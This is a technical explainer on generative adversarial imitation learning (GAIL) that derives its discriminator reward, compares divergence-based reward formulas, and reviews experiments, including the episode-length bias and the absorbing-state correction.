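When the expert is deterministic, IRL with a constant $\psi$ can approach its optimum but never reach it, even with unlimited data. Under entropy regularisation the learner's policy is $e^{Q-V}$, which is positive for every action as long as the rewards are finite. The expert in the two-state world never stays in A, so no finite reward makes the learner match it. For any policy $\pi$ whose probabilities are all positive, setting $r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$ makes $V=0$ solve the equations, and the learner reproduces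 $\pi$. Under this construction, a wrong choice with probability 0.01 has reward $\log 0.01=-4.6$. For a probability of one in a million the reward is $-13.8$, and for zero it would have to be minus infinity.

Ho and Ermon's proof assumes that some reward attains the optimum, so its claim of exact matching does not cover an expert for which no reward does. A reviewer of the paper had asked for the missing assumption, Slater's condition. One version of this condition requires the expert's occupancy to be positive wherever some policy's occupancy is positive, so a deterministic expert with a real choice of actions does not satisfy it. If the rewards are bounded, an optimum exists again, but the learner keeps a small probability of error.

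The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, and optimisation over all policies. Neither assumption holds for neural networks in continuous environments, and the objective is generally not convex in a network's parameters, so in practice the theorem guides algorithm design but does not guarantee convergence. For such environments, Ho and Ermon wanted a $\psi$ that allows a rich set of rewards and penalises mismatches smoothly. With the regulariser they chose, $\psi^*$ measures how well a classifier can tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's.

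## Generative adversarial imitation learning: how the algorithm works

GAIL's classifier comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) as a way to produce artificial images and other data. A GAN has two neural networks. The generator $G$ turns random noise into samples, and the discriminator $D$ gives the probability that a sample $x$ came from the real data. Training alternates between making the discriminator more accurate and changing the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes:

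$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[\log(1-D(x))].$$

In GAIL, the policy is the generator, the demonstrations are the real data, and the samples are state-action pairs. A GAN can train its generator by backpropagating from the discriminator's output through the sample to the generator's weights. Because a policy's samples depend on an environment whose dynamics the learner doesn't know, GAIL instead turns the discriminator's output into a reward and trains the policy with reinforcement learning.

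### From the regulariser to a classifier

Ho and Ermon did not simply borrow the GAN objective. They derived it from their theorem by choosing a particular regulariser, $\psi_{GA}$. In terms of rewards, it allows only positive ones and charges

$$\psi_{GA}(-r)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\Bigl[r(s,a)-\log\bigl(1-e^{-r(s,a)}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The bracketed term grows without limit as the reward approaches zero, reaches its minimum at $r=\log 2\approx0.693$, and then grows roughly linearly with $r$. The penalty therefore discourages near-zero rewards for the expert's state-action pairs. Pairs that the expert never visits have $\rho_E=0$ and add nothing to the penalty. The reward can be any positive function, so no one has to choose features.

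The theorem needs the conjugate $\psi_{GA}^*$, which is the expert's largest lead over the learner after subtracting this penalty. The lead contains $\rho_E r$ and the penalty subtracts the same quantity, so the two cancel and leave

$$\sum_{s,a}\Bigl[\rho_E\log(1-e^{-r})-\rho_\pi r\Bigr].$$

Now write $D=1-e^{-r}$, which lies between 0 and 1 for any positive reward. Then $r=-\log(1-D)$, and

$$\psi_{GA}^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)=\max_D\sum_{s,a}\Bigl[\rho_E(s,a)\log D(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)\log\bigl(1-D(s,a)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

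This is the GAN objective for state-action pairs, and also the standard score for a classifier that outputs probabilities. Choosing the best reward under $\psi_{GA}$ is therefore the same as training the best classifier. Ho and Ermon use $D$ for the probability that a pair came from the learner, so their formulas swap $D$ and $1-D$, and their cost $\log D$ corresponds to the reward $-\log(1-D)$ here. They also prove that a family of classification losses gives regularisers in the same way, each with its own measure of mismatch.

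### The best discriminator and the Jensen-Shannon divergence

If $D$ can be any function, its value at one pair doesn't constrain its value at another, so each term of the sum can be maximised separately. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives

$$\frac{\rho_E}{D}-\frac{\rho_\pi}{1-D}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D^*(s,a)=\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

In the two-state world, with the expert that goes straight to B and the learner that leaves A only half the time, this gives:

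| State and action | Expert's visits | Learner's visits | $D^*$ | Reward $-\log(1-D^*)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0.909 | 0 | 0 |
| A, switch | 1 | 0.909 | 0.524 | 0.742 |
| B, stay | 9 | 8.182 | 0.524 | 0.742 |
| B, switch | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

Staying in A identifies the learner with certainty. The other two pairs are only weak evidence for the expert, because the learner visits them almost as often as the expert does.

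Putting $D^*$ back into the objective shows what the policy minimises. Let $p_E$ and $p_\pi$ be the occupancy measures scaled to sum to 1, and let $m$ be their average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of them with $m$:

$$D_{JS}(p_E,p_\pi)=\tfrac12D_{KL}(p_E\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12D_{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,m).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues show that the best discriminator's score is $-\log4+2D_{JS}$. The constant $-\log 4$ is the score for answering 1/2 every time. Unscaled occupancy measures multiply the whole expression by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which changes only its weight relative to the entropy term. Ho and Ermon define the divergence without the halves and write GAIL's objective as

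$$\min_\pi\; D_{JS}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E)-\lambda H(\pi),$$

where $\lambda\ge0$ sets the weight on causal entropy. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* treats this as the standard example of adversarial occupancy matching.

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and it never exceeds $\log2$. For the two-state learner it is 0.033. It is finite here, unlike the KL divergence with the learner first, because the average $m$ includes the learner's own visits and so is positive wherever the learner goes. Strictly, the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is a metric and the divergence itself is not, as *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) notes, although Ho and Ermon call their objective "a true metric".

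### The training loop

The algorithm starts with a policy network with weights $\theta$, a discriminator network with weights $w$, and a fixed set of demonstrations. It then repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Take one gradient step on $w$ that raises the average of $\log D_w$ over the expert's pairs plus the average of $\log(1-D_w)$ over the learner's.
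3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward $-\log(1-D_w(s,a))$ and take one policy step that raises the expected return.
4. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

For the policy step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far the action probabilities can move in one update. Its direction comes from an estimate of

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,Q(s,a)\bigr]+\lambda\nabla_\theta H(\pi_\theta),$$

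where $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted reward that the learner collects from that pair onwards.

$Q$ includes later rewards, so an action becomes more likely if it leads to states where the learner can behave like the expert. In the two-state world, under the rewards in the table, $Q$ in state A is 7.42 for switching and 6.07 for staying, since a learner that stays gets no reward for that step and will probably switch soon afterwards. The update therefore raises the probability of switching. Behavioural cloning would also raise it, but by comparing the learner's actions in A with the expert's. GAIL's policy step uses the expert's actions only through the discriminator.

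The policy step has to be small because the reward is only valid near the current policy. Suppose the expert now leaves A half the time and the learner leaves 90% of the time. The learner stays in A too rarely, so the best discriminator gives (A, stay) a reward of 2.23 and the other pairs 0.65. A full reinforcement learning run on these rewards would produce a policy that stays in A forever, with 10 discounted visits to (A, stay) compared with the expert's 0.909. With small steps, the reward for staying falls as the learner stays more often, and the incentive to stay more disappears when the learner's visits match the expert's. This is why Ho and Ermon describe the discriminator as a local cost function.

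### What the discriminator estimates

Rearranging the formula for the best discriminator gives

$$\frac{D^*(s,a)}{1-D^*(s,a)}=\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

The right-hand side is the density ratio, and its logarithm is the discriminator's logit, the number the network computes before converting it to a probability. GAIL's reward is $\log(1+\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into two parts, estimating the ratio and assigning a reward to it. Other algorithms use the same ratio with different reward formulas.

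The ratio does not show how often the expert visits a pair. In the first two-state example, it is 1.1 both for switching in A, where the expert's occupancy is 1, and for staying in B, where it is 9. The ratio also doesn't show what the expert wants, because an expert who values being in B and one who merely dislikes A would leave the same recordings and produce the same discriminator. The ratio for a given pair changes whenever the learner's policy does, even though the expert's behaviour is fixed.

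This analysis applies to the optimal discriminator, which a trained network only approximates. *PDM* (2026), which uses a discriminator to train legged robots, states the same limitation for its own reward, an estimated log-ratio whose accuracy depends on how close the trained discriminator is to the optimal one.

With finite data, the best possible discriminator is undesirable. When states are real numbers, a learner will practically never repeat a recorded pair exactly. A discriminator with no restrictions could therefore score 1 on every recorded pair and 0 on everything else, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the recordings would be at its maximum for good and bad policies alike. So $\psi_{GA}$ does not by itself solve the problem that the recordings miss almost every pair. The method depends on a network of limited size that gives similar scores to similar pairs. It also helps to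 leave the discriminator partly trained. Goodfellow and colleagues take only a few discriminator steps per round because full optimisation would be slow and would overfit a finite dataset.

### One half everywhere

If the learner matches the expert exactly, $\rho_\pi=\rho_E$ and the best discriminator outputs 1/2 on every pair they visit. The reward on each of these pairs is then $\log2\approx0.693$. A new policy trained from scratch with this discriminator would therefore receive a constant reward, and all policies that stay on those pairs would earn the same return. On pairs that neither the expert nor the learner visits, the formula for the best discriminator gives 0/0, and the network's output depends on how training happened to go. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) notes the value of 1/2 and describes a later method, AIRL, which changes the discriminator's form to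 make a reward recoverable from it.

In practice, training stops before the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, and it may still give low scores to some clumsy behaviour, but the theory doesn't guarantee this. The policy learned from a changing sequence of rewards, and the final reward function need not encode the behaviour it learned.

Training is also far from guaranteed to reach this point. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that GANs converge if the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round and the generator's distribution changes in small enough steps. They assume that training adjusts the distribution directly, so their proof doesn't cover adjusting the weights of a neural network.

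The entropy term can also keep GAIL from settling at exact imitation. *C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) models training with differential equations for the policy and the discriminator, assuming unlimited data and network capacity. In this model, the discriminator stops changing at exact imitation, but the entropy term still pushes the policy towards more randomness, so the system drifts away. Without the entropy term ($\lambda=0$), exact imitation is an equilibrium.

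For example, the expert in the two-state world never stays in A. A learner that stays there with a small probability $\varepsilon$ adds a divergence roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, but gains entropy roughly proportional to $-\varepsilon\log\varepsilon$, which is larger when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Any positive $\lambda$ therefore leaves some imitation error. Even with $\lambda=0$, training does not necessarily converge to a stationary point. Luo and colleagues report that GAIL's training curves oscillate in practice, and they add a term to the objective to damp the oscillations.

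### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a three-dimensional humanoid walk. Each task had a known reward, which they used to train an expert with TRPO and to score the imitators. They withheld this reward from the imitators during training. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. Later papers, including the one by Chirra and colleagues, by convention keep only every 20th step of a recording.

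They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and with two feature-based methods, one using Abbeel and Ng's class of rewards and the other Syed and Schapire's. All the policies had the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 units. These are the average scores for the smallest datasets on six of the tasks:

| Task (demonstrations) | Random | Cloning | Abbeel-Ng rewards | Syed-Schapire rewards | GAIL | Expert |
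|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (4) | −282 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper (4) | 14 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker (4) | 1 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant (4) | −70 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid (80) | 123 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher (4) | −43 | −11 | not tested | not tested | −67 | −4 |

On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, GAIL reached at least 0.7 for almost every task and dataset size. On Humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioral cloning stayed below 0.6 even with 240 demonstrations. Cloning did catch up on other tasks, such as Hopper, where its raw score rose from 51 with 4 demonstrations to 3,384 with 25.

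Behavioral cloning beat GAIL on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. With 4 demonstrations, GAIL scored worse than a random policy, and a small entropy bonus improved its score only to −32. With 18 demonstrations, cloning scored −4.8 and GAIL without the bonus scored −8.3. Ho and Ermon used no entropy bonus on the other eight tasks, so most of their results come from occupancy matching alone.

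GAIL's advantage over the feature-based methods was large on the harder tasks and negligible on the easy ones. Ho and Ermon write that GAIL always did best on the three classic control tasks, but in their own results the method with Abbeel and Ng's rewards is slightly ahead on Mountain Car for three of the four dataset sizes. Some scores also vary a lot, such as GAIL's 4,878 on Walker, which has a standard deviation of 2,848. Ho and Ermon averaged over seven training runs for the four smallest tasks, but for the larger ones they report only the variation over 50 trajectories. This doesn't show how much the result would change if one trained again, which matters because GAIL is known to oscillate.

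*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) raised a different concern, that an always-positive reward encourages the agent to prolong the episode regardless of what the discriminator has learned.

GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. Four demonstrations of HalfCheetah contain about 200 state-action pairs, while training used 25 million (500 iterations of 50,000). Training on Humanoid used 75 million. A physical robot acting 50 times a second would have to move continuously for almost six days to generate 25 million pairs. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that GAIL needed about as much interaction as TRPO did to train the expert from the true reward, and they suggest starting from a cloned policy to reduce it.

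### Demonstrations without actions

A video of someone walking shows how the body moves but not the signals to the muscles. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, adapted GAIL to such recordings by giving the discriminator a state and the next state, $D(s,s')$, instead of a state and an action. The rest of the loop is unchanged. Their method, GAIfO, matches the state-transition occupancy

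$$\rho_\pi(s,s')=\sum_a\rho_\pi(s,a)\,P(s'|s,a).$$

In the two-state world, using only state transitions loses no information about actions, because a move from A to B shows that the agent switched. In general, two actions can have the same effect, so different policies can have the same transition occupancy. Torabi and colleagues accept this ambiguity because they aim to reproduce the expert's effect on the environment.

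Matching single states would be too weak, because an agent running round a circular track visits the same positions in either direction. Only the transitions show which way it runs. But *Learning from Observation* (2025) points out that matching transitions assumes the learner can make the same transitions as the expert, which may not be true if their bodies differ.

On four simulated tasks, including Hopper and Walker, GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL, which also had the expert's actions. Torabi and colleagues then tested GAIfO on images, giving the discriminator three consecutive greyscale frames so that it could detect movement. GAIfO did worse than the expert, which had access to the exact state, but as well as a TRPO agent trained on images with the true reward. This suggests that much of the shortfall came from using images rather than from imitation. However, the videos showed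 the same simulated body that the learner controlled, so these results are little evidence that GAIfO can learn from internet videos of people, which was part of the motivation.

### Several agents

*Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to groups of agents that cooperate or compete. In the general version, each agent has its own discriminator, which compares that agent's behaviour with that of the corresponding expert. A centralised version, for agents that share a goal, gives them all the same reward. A third version, for two opponents, makes one agent's reward the negative of the other's.

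In a task where one agent knows the destination and must communicate it to another that can move, the centralised version reached expert level with 200 demonstrations, while cloning remained well below it with 400. In a chase, where the learners had to escape from cloned pursuers, separate discriminators gave an average score of −85.0, compared with −91.4 for a shared reward and −93.2 for cloning. Song and colleagues also had walkers carry a plank over bumpy ground after demonstrations on flat ground with heavier weights. The adversarially trained walkers had practised on the bumpy ground, which cloning does not allow, and failed 26.2% of the time, compared with 39.8% for the cloned walkers.

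When other agents can respond, good average scores are not enough, and the usual standard is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) show in *Matching Multiple Experts* that learners can exactly match the occupancy measure of experts who are in equilibrium and still be far from equilibrium.

The reason is that the occupancy measure leaves the policy undetermined in states the policy never reaches. This is harmless for a single agent, because an agent that matches the expert never reaches those states either, but in a game another player can lead it there. Bergerault and colleagues adapt an example in which the experts' response in such a state gives a player no reason to go there, but the learned policy responds differently. A player who deviates then gains $1/(1-\gamma)-1$, which is 9 when $\gamma=0.9$. *Multi-agent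 imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) describes an earlier and broader result, that in some games the regret of any non-interactive learner grows in proportion to the length of the game.

If the experts visit every state, matching their state-action pairs exactly recovers their equilibrium, but matching states alone is not enough. In another example by Bergerault and colleagues, a team of experts and a team of learners visit all three states equally often, but the experts earn an average of 2/3 per step and the learners lose 1, because they reach the same states by different joint actions.

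If each expert's policy is the best response to anything the others might do, imperfect imitation still limits how much any player can gain by deviating. With $n$ players and an average error of $\varepsilon$ in their action probabilities, that gain is at most $2n\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. For two players, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this limit is 4, compared with a largest possible gain of 20. Few competitive games meet the condition, because in most of them the best move depends on the opponent.

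## Turning the discriminator's output into a reward

GAIL uses the reward $-\log(1-D)$, but other functions of the discriminator's output $D$ can also serve as rewards. If the discriminator is optimal, each of these rewards is a function of the density ratio $u=\rho_E/\rho_\pi=D/(1-D)$.

The formula affects which mismatches the learner has the most incentive to remove. It also affects whether training favors long or short episodes, a bias that has nothing to do with imitation and has misled a good deal of research.

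### Four formulas

Four reward formulas recur in the literature. AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) uses the discriminator's logit as the reward. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) introduces FAIRL, a variant of AIRL.

| Reward | As a function of $u$ | Range | Value at $D=1/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ (GAIL) | $\log(1+u)$ | 0 and above | 0.693 |
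| $\log D$ | $-\log(1+1/u)$ | 0 and below | −0.693 |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ (AIRL) | $\log u$ | any number | 0 |
| FAIRL | $-u\log u$ | 0.368 and below | 0 |

In the two-state world, with the expert that goes straight to B and the learner that leaves A only half the time, the formulas give very different rewards:

| State and action | $u$ | GAIL | $\log D$ | AIRL | FAIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
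| A, stay | 0 | 0 | $-\infty$ | $-\infty$ | 0 |
| A, switch | 1.1 | 0.742 | −0.647 | 0.095 | −0.105 |
| B, stay | 1.1 | 0.742 | −0.647 | 0.095 | −0.105 |

The expert never stays in A, so an ideal discriminator outputs 0 for staying there. The GAIL reward is then 0, while $\log D$ and the AIRL reward are negative infinity. In practice these penalties are finite because a trained network never outputs exactly 0, and programmers often clip the logit as well. Ghasemipour and colleagues kept it between −10 and 10, so the AIRL reward for staying in A would be no lower than −10.

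The GAIL reward is nearly flat where the learner visits a state-action pair too often ($u$ near 0) and keeps growing where it visits too rarely. Chirra and colleagues describe this reward as an incentive to fill gaps and $\log D$ as a penalty for excess visits. Papers disagree about which reward GAIL uses. Ghasemipour and colleagues write it as $\log D$, so their remark that GAIL only discourages excess visits applies to that formula, not to the one in Ho and Ermon's derivation.

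### From a divergence to a reward

An f-divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions by averaging a function of their ratio. With the occupancy measures scaled to sum to 1, it is

$$D_f(p_E\,\|\,p_\pi)=\sum_{s,a}p_\pi(s,a)\,f\!\left(\frac{p_E(s,a)}{p_\pi(s,a)}\right),$$

where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. Three choices of $f$ cover most of the literature:

- $f(u)=-\log u$ gives the KL divergence with the learner first, which most papers call reverse KL.
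- $f(u)=u\log u$ gives the KL divergence with the expert first, or forward KL.
- $f(u)=u\log u-(1+u)\log\frac{1+u}{2}$ gives twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

To get a reward from $f$, we use the fact that the policy step holds the discriminator fixed. If the learner visits one pair slightly more often, the divergence changes at the rate $f(u)-u f'(u)$. The reward that makes a policy step reduce the divergence is therefore $u f'(u)-f(u)$. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) derives a gradient for fitting a reward that contains the same expression with its sign reversed.

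For reverse KL, this reward is $\log u-1$, which is the AIRL formula minus a constant. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, it is $\log(1+u)-\log 2$, the GAIL formula minus a constant. Chirra and colleagues don't name the divergence behind $\log D$, but by the same calculation it is twice $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(m\,\|\,p_E)$, where $m$ is the average of the two distributions. Like reverse KL, this divergence is infinite if the learner does anything the expert never does.

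Ni and colleagues dispute that the full AIRL algorithm, whose discriminator has a special structure, minimises reverse KL between state distributions. But the result follows directly from the calculation above when the discriminator is an ordinary one.

For forward KL, the calculation gives the ratio $u$ as the reward. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses this reward in its forward KL algorithm. Ghasemipour and colleagues rejected it because its average over the learner's own visits is 1 for every policy, so they concluded that it provides no training signal. They proposed $-u\log u$ instead, because its average is exactly minus the forward KL.

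Both statements about averages assume a new discriminator for every policy, but the discriminator stays fixed during a policy step. With it fixed at its two-state values, the ratio gives a reward of 1.1 for each of the expert's pairs and 0 for staying in A, which is a good signal. The FAIRL reward gives −0.105 for the expert's pairs and 0 for staying in A, so the best response is to stay in A forever. A learner that moved toward this policy and left A only 10% of the time would raise the forward KL from 0.095 to 0.642.

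The FAIRL reward increases with $u$ only up to $u=1/e$, or $D=0.27$. It can therefore guide a learner that the discriminator can easily distinguish from the expert, but not one that is already close to the expert. This may be why FAIRL has worked on some tasks and failed badly on others.

### What each divergence punishes

All of these divergences are zero when the learner matches the expert, so the choice between them matters when an exact match is impossible. Ke and colleagues return to the expert who passes an obstacle on either side equally often, and to a learner that can't cover both sides without covering the middle. Here are the divergences for two compromises, treating the path as a choice among left, right and straight into the obstacle:

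| Learner | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | infinite | 0.693 | 0.216 |
| A third each: left, right, obstacle | 0.405 | infinite | 0.132 |

Forward KL penalises leaving out anything the expert does, so it ranks the learner that crashes a third of the time above the one that always goes left. Reverse KL penalises doing anything the expert doesn't do, which reverses that ranking. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is finite for both learners and, in this example, ranks them the same way as forward KL. This agrees with experiments by Ke and colleagues, in which learners trained with reverse KL settled on one of the expert's options, while those trained with forward KL or Jensen-Shannon blended them.

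Ghasemipour and colleagues asked whether adversarial methods outperform behavioural cloning because of the direction of the divergence or because they match the expert's states as well as its actions. Cloning uses forward KL on the expert's actions. With four demonstrations of the simulated robot Ant, cloning scored 82, while adversarial training scored 6,024 with the AIRL reward and 6,607 with the FAIRL reward. On all four of their tasks, the two adversarial methods differed much less from each other than from cloning. The researchers concluded that matching states matters most.

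That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence about the role of KL direction is weak. The FAIRL reward doesn't follow the gradient of forward KL, and the paper acknowledges that testing the preference for one mode over several would require experts with several distinct ways of doing the task. The two methods also needed tuning over quite different reward scales, 2 to 16 for AIRL and 64 to 256 for FAIRL.

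Unbounded divergences can also be hard to optimise. In *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020) tried several f-divergences for imitating experts whose actions are unknown. They found that minimising these divergences by reinforcement learning was prone to numerical instability, and they had to rewrite the objective to get reliable training.

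### How a constant reward changes behaviour

Deriving a reward from a divergence ignores additive constants. Adding a constant $c$ to every step of an episode of $T$ steps adds $cT$ to its undiscounted total, which makes no difference if all episodes are equally long. Ghasemipour and colleagues state this assumption in their proofs, but it fails in many tasks because an episode ends when a robot falls over or reaches its goal.

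If the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 1/2 for everything, the GAIL reward is 0.693 per step. With $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted total is 6.6 over 10 steps and 69.3 over 1,000, so the agent gains by keeping the episode going. Under $\log D$ the totals have the opposite sign, so the agent does best to end the episode immediately. The AIRL reward is zero in this case, but early in training the discriminator usually distinguishes the learner from the expert. At $D=0.1$ the AIRL reward is $-2.2$ per step, and the agent again benefits from ending the episode early.

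*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. With the GAIL reward and a discriminator fixed at 1/2, the robot scored about 1,000 without any demonstrations. This was roughly a third of the expert's score and better than behavioural cloning. A good score on such a task is therefore poor evidence that the policy has learned anything from the discriminator.

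On tasks that end in success, the same bonus does harm. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* gives an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. The learner moves to the second state, goes back, returns and only then enters the goal. The best discriminator gives $D=1/2$ for the move to the second state, 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for the move back, so the GAIL rewards are 0.693, 1.099 and 0. With $\gamma=0.99$, the expert's route earns

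$$0.693+0.99\times1.099=1.78,$$

while the detour earns

$$0.693+0+0.99^2\times0.693+0.99^3\times1.099=2.44.$$

The discriminator correctly identifies the step back as a mistake, but the lowest reward it can assign is 0, and stepping back gives the agent another chance to earn 0.693.

Retraining the discriminator doesn't help much. A learner that loops forever and the expert both spend half their steps moving to the second state, so the reward for that move stays at 0.693 and the loop returns 34.8 in total. The learner would leave the loop only if the goal step had a reward of about 34.5. For that, the step would have to make up a share of the expert's steps about $10^{15}$ times as large as its share of the learner's.

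### Absorbing states

The mistake is in how the end of an episode is handled. Occupancy measures sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$ only if the process goes on forever, so a finished episode is usually extended with an absorbing state that the agent never leaves. Implementations of GAIL and AIRL drop this state from the data, which amounts to giving it a reward of zero. Zero is lower than any other value the GAIL reward can take and higher than any value $\log D$ can take.

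*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* puts the absorbing state back, for the expert and the learner alike, and lets the discriminator score it. Each state gets an extra input that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere. If $r_{\text{abs}}$ is the resulting reward for one step in the absorbing state, the last real step is worth its own reward plus

$$\gamma r_{\text{abs}}+\gamma^2 r_{\text{abs}}+\gamma^3 r_{\text{abs}}+\dots$$

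In the looping example, the discounted visits and the new GAIL rewards are:

| State and action | Expert's visits | Learner's visits | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state, move to second | 1 | 1.98 | 0.409 |
| Second state, move back | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Second state, move to goal | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.703 |
| Absorbing state | 98.01 | 96.06 | 0.703 |

The expert's route now earns 70.0 and the detour 69.0. The expert spends 98% of its discounted time in the absorbing state, so finishing quickly has become part of the behaviour to imitate.

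On a simulated arm that had to reach one of three blocks in as few steps as possible, the uncorrected GAIL reward failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected version learned the task quickly. The sum over absorbing steps has a closed form, $\gamma r_{\text{abs}}/(1-\gamma)$, but using it directly made training much less stable than letting the reinforcement learning algorithm estimate the value. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) criticizes the method for requiring a wrapper around every environment to supply the extra states.

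Recent work often adjusts the reward by hand instead. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes the problem for robot manipulation tasks that end on success. When the learned reward has a known upper bound, it subtracts that bound, which penalizes every step. For legged robots, *PDM* instead clips the logit so that the reward is never negative, because negative rewards can shorten episodes.

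*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) found that when the discriminator is stronger, simulated drivers receive lower rewards and so have less reason to avoid collisions, which end the episode. The paper adds an offset that keeps the average reward at a chosen target, however accurate the discriminator is. All three adjustments require the designer to know whether a longer episode is better, which is a safe assumption for driving and walking. With the absorbing-state correction, this is determined by the demonstrations instead.

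### Learning from old experience

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* also addresses the large amount of interaction that GAIL needs. GAIL discards its trajectories after each policy update. The newer method instead stores every step in a buffer and trains the policy with TD3, an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen by earlier versions of the policy. Each time it draws a step from the buffer, it recomputes the reward with the latest discriminator. These changes cut the required interaction by a factor of 10 on average.

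The discriminator also trains on the buffer, so it compares the expert with a mixture of all the learner's past policies rather than the current one. Weighting each stored step by how likely the current policy is to reach it would correct this, but those weights are hard to estimate, and the method worked without them. Omitting them weakens the theory somewhat, because even a learner that matches the expert exactly still has its old mistakes in the buffer, so the best discriminator doesn't settle at 1/2.

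### Restraining the discriminator

A discriminator that becomes too accurate too early gives all of the learner's pairs nearly the same low score, so the scores don't show which actions were less bad. *PDM* calls this early saturation and describes a common cause in robotics. Recordings of people, once converted to a robot's joints, may contain sliding feet or impossible forces, and the discriminator can separate them from the learner's data by these artefacts alone.

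Several regularisers limit how sharply the discriminator can separate the data:

- A gradient penalty adds a cost for steep changes in the discriminator's output as its input changes, so that similar pairs get similar rewards. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* uses one, and *PDM* applies it to samples from both sides.
- Spectral normalisation rescales each layer's weights so that the layer can't magnify differences between inputs.
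- Dropout switches off random inputs and units during training, and weight decay shrinks the weights. Both are standard in supervised learning.

Preventing the discriminator from becoming too accurate is not enough to produce a good policy. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table-top ball game, trained GAIL and froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the learner's samples exceeded 75%. Training looked healthy, with discriminator accuracy at 55–60% and loss at about 0.68, close to the 0.693 of random guessing, but the learner played badly.

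The discriminator's logit fell steadily as the player moved away from the ball, so it had learned one real feature of expert play. Staying near the ball isn't enough to play well, though, and *KlaskTron-IL* suggests using the discriminator to find features to include in a hand-written reward instead.

### Half a million trained agents

By 2021, researchers had proposed dozens of changes to GAIL but had rarely tested them together. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 500,000 agents on 10 tasks. Five tasks involved simulated walking or running and used demonstrations from trained policies. The other five used a simulated five-fingered hand to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The door and hammer tasks each counted twice, once with demonstrations from a trained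 policy and once with demonstrations from people.

They drew the settings at random, so a result wouldn't depend on one lucky combination, and scored each agent by its average true return over all of training. For each design choice they report the 95th percentile of these scores, which the best of 13 random configurations has about an even chance of exceeding. This makes the comparison fairer than most, but choosing configurations this way requires the true reward, which someone with only demonstrations would not have.

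Without the absorbing-state correction, the GAIL reward did much better than the alternatives on the five tasks where longer episodes go with better behaviour. The correction removed this advantage. Orsini and colleagues conclude that much of the learning without the correction came from the survival bonus rather than from imitation.

With the correction, the AIRL reward was best on every task with demonstrations from trained policies, and $\log D$ was only marginally worse. The GAIL reward did worse on the humanoid and pen tasks. The FAIRL reward did so badly in the first round that Orsini and colleagues dropped it. It did poorly mainly with off-policy algorithms, and they suspect the exponential term is the cause, since capping large rewards helped considerably.

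With human demonstrations, the order reversed and the GAIL reward was best. Orsini and colleagues suggest that a bounded divergence helps when the learner can't match the expert exactly. The demonstrators chose when to stop, some after more than 200 steps, while the learner always had exactly 200. They also paused to think, and a policy that sees only the current state reproduces such pauses poorly.

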